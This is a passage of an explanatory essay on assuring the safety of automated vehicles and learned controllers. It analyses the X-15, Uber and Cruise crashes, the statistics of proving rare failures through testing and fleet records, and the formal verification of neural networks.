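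The main mechanism was a common cause, a single electrical disturbance that degraded the controls, the instruments and the ground's data together. Adams had no reliable backup information at that altitude. A changed input made matters worse, because the display showed different information after the mode changed. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, likewise point to interactions between systems and to oversights in the cockpit interface's design.

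An analysis of each part alone would have approved the probe, and the managers' testing policy in effect did so. They had required tests of experimental equipment under flight conditions only if it counted as "flight critical", and a broken probe by itself would only make the programme lose some measurements. The display worked in both modes, and the aircraft had already made 64 flights. Such an analysis would have caught one weakness, since engineers knew that the adaptive controller tended to oscillate near maximum gain. Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by switching off the adaptive controller, but he needed time to remember to do so.

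### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists, in order, the labels and predictions that the software assigned to the pedestrian.

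| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
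| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian about 350 feet away, which left plenty of time to stop. But Uber's system discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, and software needs positions from at least two times to estimate which way something is moving. Each time the label changed, the system treated a person walking steadily across the road as a new object with no past. If a label lasted long enough, the path predictor assumed a typical goal for that kind of object, which for a vehicle or bicycle meant travelling along its lane. The system could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept the label "pedestrian" for a while, and it never assigned that label.

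This is both a changed input and a broken contract. The path predictor needed labels that persisted, but the classifier did not guarantee them. Testing the classifier on separate images could have produced a good score without showing how often its labels changed.

The system then delayed braking because Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When avoiding a collision required hard braking, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. If the car could no longer avoid the collision after that second without exceeding the system's braking limits, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car only gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact.

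By a rough calculation, braking one second earlier could have prevented the collision or made it much slower. The car was travelling at 43.2 mph when the suppression began, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if applied immediately. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so a collision might still have occurred, but at a much lower speed. One second later, the car had less than four metres left, and the same braking would have reduced its speed only from about 40 mph to about 36 mph.

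The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off whenever the automated system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. A shared resource and another conflict of priorities therefore led Uber to remove a backup. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

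The operator was the remaining safeguard, but was streaming a television show on a phone and had spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The operator looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car, so it relied on one person to catch the system's mistakes, and that person behaved as though the system would make none. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

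The automated system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip, and investigators found no relevant mechanical defect. Reviewers who examined each part alone would have found sensors that detected the pedestrian, a braking delay that reduced false alarms, a sensible reason for disabling the Volvo's system, and a trained operator to handle what the automation could not. They would also have found that the path predictor made no allowance for people crossing where they should not, which was a plain deficiency.

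### The Cruise crash of 2023

On 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, waited at a red light in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. After their light turned green, a pedestrian began to cross on the far side of the junction, against the signal. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) draws on two investigations commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what happened next.

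The robotaxi's learned predictor correctly forecast that the pedestrian would clear its lane in time. The car kept accelerating, although California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. Oncoming traffic then blocked the pedestrian, who stopped in the Nissan's lane. Nearly five seconds before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, its predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the software did not consider collisions between other road users, so the car continued as normal.

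The Nissan struck the pedestrian, who ended up in the robotaxi's lane about 21 feet ahead of it. Immediate braking would have avoided a second collision. But by then the robotaxi was tracking the pedestrian only intermittently. It sent its braking command half a second later and hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph. One of the robotaxi's front wheels ran over the pedestrian, and the robotaxi stopped.

The car stayed still for about a twentieth of a second. The collision detector had classified the impact as a side collision, partly because the pedestrian was so close that the car's body blocked the laser scanners' view. The software was designed to make the car pull over after a side collision. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car also failed to identify that it was already in the lane beside the kerb. So it drove towards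 the kerb, dragging the trapped pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The pedestrian survived with severe injuries. The dragging ended because a wheel slipped against the pedestrian's legs, which the car registered as a problem with its own motion. According to Koopman, the dragging might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The car never recognised that someone was underneath, although one of its cameras had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout.

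The failure again came mainly from a changed input. Poor tracking led the software to misclassify the collision and therefore choose the wrong manoeuvre. Clearing the road also conflicted with staying still after a collision, and the software chose between them using the collision type alone. Remote assistants connected within five seconds and could see and hear what was happening, but the car was already moving. If it had waited for their approval, they could have kept it where it was.

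The pull-over manoeuvre would have passed a test that began with a genuine side collision. The emergency stop would also have passed a test, since the car did brake for an object that it could no longer identify. The collision detector might not have passed a thorough test. The engineering consultancy Exponent found no hardware or software failure, as Koopman notes, but the detector still produced the wrong result. Cruise itself treated the problem as a defect. According to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, the company recalled the software in 950 vehicles because a car might pull over after a collision when it should remain stationary.

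### Were these just ordinary mistakes?

There is a good case that better engineers and managers would have prevented all three accidents. Testing the X-15's probe in thin air might well have revealed the arcing, and Barshi and colleagues think the flight was very likely recoverable if the ground had aborted it when the warnings came. Uber's operators already knew that people sometimes crossed the road away from crosswalks. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. The changes Uber made after the crash needed no scientific breakthrough. It changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, kept an object's history when its label changed, and phased out the braking delay.

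Two of the systems were also still experimental. Thompson and Welsh write in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that nobody seriously tried to optimise the performance of the adaptive controllers of the X-15's era. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky offer a provably correct redesign in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. But Cruise already had permission to carry paying passengers without a driver.

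Critics of Perrow can add that Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin have studied complex organisations with excellent safety records. Airliners have also become several times safer since the 1980s, while their cockpits have become more automated. This should not have happened if complexity made accidents inevitable at a fixed rate.

I think the objection refutes the claim that these three accidents were unavoidable, but it gives much less support to the idea that assurance can be complete. An interaction is easy to test for once someone has named the parts involved, but a machine with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, and engineers can rule out many by keeping parts separate. But to separate parts, they need to know how those parts might affect one another, and the X-15's managers believed the probe was already separate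 in every way that mattered.

The surroundings add still more to the list. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that a robotaxi has to respond reasonably to the vast majority of adverse events that other people cause. That seems right as a standard, but it does not give the developers a list of those events.

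It is also not always clear which mistake was decisive. The original investigators of the X-15 crash concentrated on what happened after Adams took direct control of the thrusters. Barshi and colleagues used the same evidence but found the causes in earlier events. Leveson would not treat "management error" as an alternative explanation, because managers are among the controllers who must enforce the safety constraints. She also points out that people rarely follow written procedures exactly, particularly under time pressure. A safety argument that assumes a perfectly attentive operator therefore has a weak premise, even if the operator is to blame for looking away.

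The objection is strongest on the role of learning. The X-15 had no learned controller, and the rules that discarded the pedestrian's history in Tempe and selected the pull-over in San Francisco look like ordinary design decisions. These accidents are good evidence that analysing each part separately misses interactions, but they do little to show that learned controllers make the problem worse. The main reason to think they do is that a learned component comes with no guarantee of how it will behave. Uber's engineers could fix the rule about tracking history once they knew about it, but they still could not say when the classifier would change its label.

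## Can testing and experience rule out rare failures?

When nobody can predict how a learned component will behave, developers can still run the whole machine and count its failures. An advantage of road testing over analysing parts on paper is that it can expose the car to interactions nobody thought of. But showing that failures are rare takes a great deal of testing.

### How long a failure-free test has to be

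Suppose a machine fails with probability p in each trial, where a trial could be a mile, an hour or a landing, and no trial affects another. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is almost exactly e⁻ᵖⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, an engineer needs a run so long that a machine with rate p would have at most a 5% chance of completing it:

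e⁻ᵖⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

To show that fewer than one landing in 1,000 fails, a drone maker needs about 3,000 landings in a row without a failure, which is tedious but possible.

For airliners, however, a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Showing this by testing takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. The requirement is not excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and the system is only one of many on board.

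For cars, *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the US road fatality rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The requirement of 3/p applies only if the test produces no failures. One failure raises it to about 4.7/p, and two raise it to about 6.3/p. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed to answer harder questions, all at 95% confidence.

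| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

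The second row requires so many miles because a count of x random events is uncertain by roughly √x, so estimating the rate to within 20% requires 96 deaths. Safer cars take longer to reach that count. For a car only 5% safer than human drivers, the figure in the bottom left corner would be 215 billion miles.

The formula also assumes independent trials, and interactions can violate that assumption. If 1,000 robotaxis drive through the same power cut and all call for remote assistance, the developer has observed one trial of the fleet's response, however many miles the cars covered. A company whose cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles may have seen only two or three such events.

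### The same limit for software

In 1993, the same year as Littlewood and Strigini's paper, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about software in general. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses a target of a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli calculated that, with ten copies on test, a single failure would take about 114,000 years to appear. They then examined two ways to shorten the test.

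One approach is to fix each bug as it appears and use a statistical model to project how reliable the program will become. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

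Three teams can also write the program separately, with the system using the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers may find the same things difficult. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

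A test of feasible length also cannot establish that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, but two versions fail together once in 10 million hours because of a shared misunderstanding. A century of testing would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An analyst who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. The shared misunderstanding is an unrecognised interaction, and the analyst would be more likely to overlook it after a century without a joint failure.

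Butler and Finelli allow one exception. A system that receives one input a day in service, but can be tested on ten inputs a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing. Testing a flight controller can't be shortened this way, because the controller handles ten or more inputs every second of its working life.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because developers find and remove the most frequent faults first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

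In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the same two researchers found their basic message still valid but rejected a common reading of it. Other writers had credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can establish, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible, so they had proposed no such number. Faster computers have raised the limit by allowing more simulated tests, but the results are only as trustworthy as the simulator and the software that marks each outcome as right or wrong.

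Littlewood and Strigini also describe a dispute over how to respond to this limit. Some engineers they respect want to stop using failure probabilities for design faults, seeing them as a waste of effort and a temptation to self-delusion. Others argue that because testing cannot demonstrate a failure probability as low as one in a billion, software should be certified by its development process alone. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the choice between two development processes still depends on which leads to fewer accidents, and that is a question about probabilities. This seems right, because passengers are exposed to the failure rate whether or not anyone can measure it.

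### When most of the risk is rare

The total failure rate p can come from a few common hazards or from a great many rare ones, and the difference affects how much a fleet learns by driving. A risk has a heavy tail when very many rare events together account for a substantial share of it.

Imagine a car with ten hazards that each occur once in 100,000 miles, and another 100,000 hazards that each occur once in a billion miles. Both groups produce one event per 10,000 miles:

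10 × 1/100,000 = 100,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/10,000.

After the fleet has driven 100 million miles, each common hazard has occurred about 1,000 times, so the developers know all ten very well. Each rare hazard has occurred 0.1 times on average, and the chance that any given one has not occurred is e⁻⁰·¹, or about 90%. Roughly 90,500 of the rare hazards are therefore still unseen.

Suppose the developers have meanwhile fixed every hazard that appeared, without breaking anything. The first ten fixes removed half of the original risk, and the next 9,500 removed less than 5% of it. The car still has an event about every 11,000 miles, compared with every 5,000 at the start, and each new event is of a kind nobody has seen before. By the same 3/p rule, the fleet would have to drive 3 billion miles to encounter 95% of the rare hazards at least once.

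These rates are invented, and rare hazards may add much less risk for a real car. If there were 100 of them instead of 100,000, the risk remaining after 100 million miles would be trivial. Developers therefore need a way to tell from their own records which case applies to their car.

### Estimating the unseen share

The statistician I. J. Good published such a method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Let N be the number of events so far, and N₁ the number of kinds of event that have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of an unseen kind is

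N₁ / N.

To see why it works, consider a hazard that occurs at rate r per mile. After m miles it is still unseen with probability e⁻ʳᵐ, so on average it contributes r × e⁻ʳᵐ to the rate of unseen hazards. The probability that it has occurred exactly once is rm × e⁻ʳᵐ, which is m times that contribution. This holds for any r, so summing over all hazards gives an unseen rate of about N₁/m per mile, where N₁ is the number of hazards seen exactly once. Dividing by the total rate of events, N/m, gives N₁/N as the estimated share of events that come from unseen hazards.

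In the example, the fleet has recorded about 10,000 common events and 10,000 rare ones, so N is 20,000. About 9,050 rare hazards have occurred exactly once. The estimate is therefore 9,050/20,000, or 45%, which matches the true share of events that come from unseen hazards. The developers could have calculated the estimate without knowing how many hazards exist or how rare any of them is. If only 20 hazards had occurred exactly once, the estimate would have been 0.1%, and the developers could have concluded that the tail was light.

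The method depends on three conditions that a robotaxi company may not meet. The future has to resemble the past, with the same software on the same streets. Somebody has to notice every event, including near misses that left no mark on the car. And people have to agree on what makes two events the same kind. The Cruise dragging was the first of its kind if the kind is "car pulls over with a pedestrian trapped underneath", but one of many if the kind is "robotaxi hits pedestrian". Finer categories produce more kinds seen exactly once, which raises the estimate.

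The estimate also gives only a rate, so it can't show whether the next unseen event will be a scraped kerb or a death. It is of little use when there are very few events. If a fleet has had three serious crashes, each of a different kind, N₁/N is 100%.

### New software and new cities

All these calculations concern one machine in one set of conditions. Strictly speaking, the count restarts when either changes.

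Littlewood and Strigini point out that a faulty repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that testing can give high confidence in a repair only if the repaired program is run for a long time. Learned controllers make this harder because retraining can alter every parameter in the network, including those that governed behaviour nobody meant to change. Each later stage of ReCogDrive would have looked like a better release by its average score, even though it reacted more weakly to a stationary car.

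Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases when it compares its cars with human drivers, because smaller portions would have less statistical power. This is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but the combined miles are weaker evidence about the version now on the road. Waymo's cars cover more than 4 million miles a week, so a release in service for eight weeks would gather about 32 million. Even with no deaths, those miles alone would show only that the release's fatality rate was below about 9.4 per 100 million miles, almost nine times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

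A driving system deployed in a new city meets hazards at different rates. It may encounter an icy bridge once in a billion miles in Phoenix but weekly in Minneapolis. Waymo notes that none of the cities in its comparison has appreciable snowfall, so its record contains almost no information about driving in snow.

Waymo's early record in Atlanta was good, but it was weak evidence that its cars were safer than human drivers. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the miles its cars had driven there, and that its cars had none. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none with a probability of e⁻¹·², or 30%. According to Waymo's later figures, human drivers have 0.22 such crashes per million miles in Atlanta, so the 3/p rule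 requires about 14 million miles without one. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 8.6 million. In Austin, the rule requires about 18 million miles, and Waymo had driven 21 million without a serious crash.

### Letting earlier evidence count

The 3/p rule ignores everything except the test, so a car needs the same 275 million miles whether a careful engineering team or an amateur built it. In practice, nobody would develop a vehicle without taking abundant precautions first, as one of the researchers who later reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem writes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. It is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to what the developers could already claim.

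Assessors can answer this kind of question with Bayesian inference. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it as more miles are driven. The prior is the weak point, because few people could justify a probability for every possible rate, and a convenient choice may introduce unnoticed optimism. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors therefore make only one or two statements that they can defend, and then use the least favourable prior that fits them.

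Suppose an assessor has confidence c, from design reviews and simulation, that the failure rate is no higher than a target t. The claim to establish is the weaker one that the rate is no higher than p. In the least favourable prior, all of c sits exactly at t, where a good car is most likely to fail during the test. The remaining 1 − c sits just above p, where a car that violates the claim has its best chance of a clean record. After n failure-free miles, the odds that the claim is true are at least

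c/(1 − c) × e⁽ᵖ⁻ᵗ⁾ⁿ.

Suppose the claim is that the system's fatality rate is no higher than the human rate, and the target is a tenth of the human rate. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the system meets the target needs about 76 million failure-free miles to reach 95% confidence in the claim. One who starts at 50% needs about 300 million, and one who starts at 10% needs about 520 million. Good earlier evidence can therefore shorten the test considerably, but with weak evidence the test can be longer than the 275 million miles required by the simple rule.

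This also lets developers use experience with the old version to support c for a new release or a new city, provided they can argue that the change did no harm. According to the mailing-list post, which mentions later work on this problem, strong claims remain hard to prove and the final confidence depends heavily on the confidence beforehand. The method mostly makes that dependence visible, because an assessor who puts c at 90% for a learned controller has to explain the basis for that figure.

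### What the robotaxi record supports

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show their cars were safe through test driving alone before releasing them. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars. At its current pace, Waymo's fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months, and its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its published percentages imply the following numbers.

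| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 |
| Crashes in which any airbag deployed | About 437 | About 80 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or a death | About 58 | About 3 |

All three differences are far too large to be due to chance. With three serious crashes observed, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number extends to about nine, well below 58. Kalra and Paddock's mileages are so much higher because they are for detecting a 20% improvement, and a reduction of 80% or 95% can be detected in far fewer miles.

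Deaths are still too rare for a meaningful comparison with human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three over the same distance, and Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. It points instead to simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but they can't reveal a kind of crash that only a robotaxi would cause, such as Cruise's.

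The result also depends on the comparison group. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the area, including drunk and exhausted ones. It adjusts for which parts of a city its cars drive in but not for the time of day. The figures cover surface streets but not motorways. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. The age of the cars does not seem to explain much of the difference. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in recent models, and 92% fewer than human drivers overall.

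Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, though it publishes the underlying data and the methods have passed peer review. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has now done its own analysis of federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

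Results varied widely by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, on a small sample. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but that figure covers a longer period and measures a different outcome. A single percentage for how much safer the cars are can therefore mislead. IIHS also warns that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Other companies do not disclose their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

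Taken together, this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people per mile than human drivers would have on the same streets. The evidence does not apply to other companies' cars, and it is weaker for cities where Waymo has only just started operating.

### Safer on average, or free of hazards?

Cars can have a low average death rate even if there is a rare situation in which they always cause a death. If Waymo's cars met such a situation once in a billion miles on average, there would be about a 76% chance that they had not met it in 271.3 million miles. The hazard would add 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a tenth of the rate for human drivers, so the cars could have several such hazards and still be much safer than human drivers.

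Averages can also hide weak spots among common events. Waymo's cars had 12 airbag crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had 241. For head-on crashes, the figures were 9 and 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Someone deciding whether to allow robotaxis may not need to know that every hazard is gone. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, which published Kalra and Paddock's report. In that modelling, introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones. This is a serious argument for accepting some unknown hazards, but anyone who relies on it can no longer claim complete assurance. Waymo does not claim it either. Its stated goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, and it decides whether to release software based on a safety case, then checks that decision against the crash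 record.

Conservative Bayesian inference shows why more driving would not rule out rare failures. Let c be the assessor's confidence, before the test, that the failure rate is exactly zero. The least favourable prior puts the remaining probability, 1 − c, on a rate so close to zero that even billions of miles would probably pass without a failure. A clean record is then almost equally likely whether or not a hazard remains, so the odds stay at c/(1 − c) however far the cars drive. An assessor who wants more confidence needs evidence from the design. Littlewood and Strigini therefore treat methods that remove bugs, or prove their absence, as evidence that a program may be perfect, which is different from evidence that it seldom fails.

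## Can mathematical proof cover what testing misses?

Formal verification is a kind of design evidence that can rule out rare failures. It is a mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. In the earlier example of the landing drone, a million landings would probably miss a failure region that fills 1.6 parts in 100 million of the input space. A correct proof over that space would rule out a failure region of any size. The hard parts are completing the proof and making sure that the model, the property and the set match the real machine.

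### Bounding a network's output

Many neural networks alternate weighted sums with a simple function called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A very small network with one input and two ReLUs might compute

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

for x between 0 and 2. Suppose the output is a steering command, and an engineer wants to prove that it never exceeds 1.5.

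The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1, so its true range is [0, 1]. Nobody can plot a network with thousands of inputs, so a verification tool computes bounds on the output. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks the smallest and largest possible value at each step. Here ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1], so their difference is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the limit of 1.5.

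The bounds are loose because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent. An output of 2 would require x to be 2 in the first term and no more than 1 in the second. *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* (Evans and Armellin, 2026) illustrates this dependency problem by subtracting the interval [a, b] from itself. The result is [a − b, b − a], although any number minus itself is zero.

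A tool can avoid the problem by keeping each term as a formula in x and splitting the domain at 1. For x between 0 and 1, the second ReLU outputs zero, so f(x) = x and the range is [0, 1]. For x between 1 and 2, both ReLUs pass their inputs through, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. Together the two halves give the true range, [0, 1]. Splitting the domain but still using plain intervals would give the wider range [0, 2].

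### Branch and bound

The same approach works for larger networks, because a network reduces to a linear formula once each ReLU is fixed as on or off. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) on-off patterns, too many for any tool to check one by one.

A branch-and-bound solver first computes bounds for the whole input set. If the bounds satisfy the property, the proof is complete. If a trial input violates the property, the solver returns it as a counterexample. Otherwise, the solver splits the set in two, or considers one ReLU's on and off cases separately, and repeats the process on each part. It can settle many parts without fixing every ReLU as on or off.

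Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. The solver α,β-CROWN won the field's main competition in 2025 and 2026. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the 2025 competition in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The solver encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines and adjusts the slope of the lower one. In the example, ReLU(x − 1) is never below the line x − 1, so f(x) is at most x − (x − 1) = 1. ReLU(x − 1) is also never above the line x/2, so f(x) is at least x − x/2, which is never negative. These lines give the true range without any split.

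### The ACAS Xu networks

The classic test case is a set of networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system's designers had computed a table of scores for every advisory in every situation, but it took up about two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in a few megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

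In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a solver that extends a standard method for linear inequalities to ReLUs and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. They also proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks. One was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Reluplex proved this for nearly all of the networks, but only for a region of inputs in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away. It also found a counterexample to another property. Some of the original runs took days, and some never finished.

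These problems are now easy. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds each. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits the problem into smaller ones, settled only 92.

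All of these properties concern a single decision, but an encounter is a closed loop of many decisions. Reachability analysis can cover the whole encounter. It starts from a set of possible states, bounds the actions the network could choose anywhere in that set, and uses the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every possible next state. It repeats this for each time step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, every run from the starting set is safe for the period analysed.

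Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran (2022) analysed the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks by working backwards from collisions. They divided the possible states into small cells and traced which earlier states could lead to the cells in which the aircraft collide. Their assumptions favoured the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed each advisory at once, and an intruder that flew straight. Where the cells were too coarse to settle the question, Bak and Tran made them smaller, until they found encounters in which the original networks steered the aircraft into a collision. This shows that proofs about single decisions can succeed for a system that fails at its main task. It does not show that any aircraft in service is unsafe, because the networks came from an early prototype.

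Closed-loop results can also depend on how the pilot responds. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of VerticalCAS, a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. In one encounter, the aircraft is about 130 feet above an intruder and sinking at 22.5 feet per second. For several of the advisories, the pilot may choose one of three accelerations, from a quarter to a third of gravity. The aircraft provably stays more than 100 feet above the intruder for the ten seconds analysed if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but not if the pilot always chooses the least helpful one.

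### The scale of current proofs

Among single networks, the 2026 competition included some with up to 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. A network's size is only a rough guide to difficulty, because the problems about the largest network concern changes to the pixels of particular images. In another set, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14% of the problems about one much smaller image network, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

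Closed-loop proofs work on a far smaller scale. The controllers in Sasaki and colleagues' competition have at most 1,000 neurons and 12 inputs. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) had used the same 12 benchmarks a year earlier in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, and the tools entered in both years settled essentially the same cases.

In one benchmark, a four-rotor drone has to rise to about one metre and stay there. The tool CORA proved this in 33 seconds for starting positions within 0.4 metres of the origin in each direction and a range of starting speeds. CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN, needed 1,024 splits of the starting set and 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove it only for a starting set a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, which is a trillionth of the volume.

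Long runs are hard to verify because the set computed at each step is slightly too large, and the next step starts from it. If each step made the set 1% too wide, it would be about 145 times too wide after 500 steps. Balancing a pole on a cart for ten seconds takes 500 steps at the benchmark's control rate. Only CORA produced a proof for this task, and only for a starting set reduced to 40% of its width in each of four directions, or 2.6% of its volume. No tool has verified the spacecraft docking benchmark for its full starting set. Simulated docking runs look stable, but the set CORA computes grows until it is useless.

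Evans and Armellin studied a different pair of spacecraft controllers. They approximated the outcome of each flight by a polynomial in the starting position, bounded the polynomial, and split the starting region wherever the approximation was poor. The first controller had to bring a spacecraft to a target from anywhere in a region 110 metres by 300 metres. An approach was acceptable if it came within a combined tolerance based on 5 metres and 1 centimetre per second. Of the 35 pieces, the 30 that passed covered 92.2% of the region.

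The second controller was for a flight from Earth to Mars, with a limit on the spacecraft's speed relative to Mars on arrival. For some directions, even the smallest error in the starting position put the spacecraft in a piece of the region whose bound on that speed exceeded the limit. Evans and Armellin suggest that this controller may be inadequate for safe operation. The bounds can overestimate the speed, so a piece that fails is not necessarily dangerous. The pieces that passed are not strictly proved safe either, because the method estimates the polynomial's error by extrapolating from its known terms.

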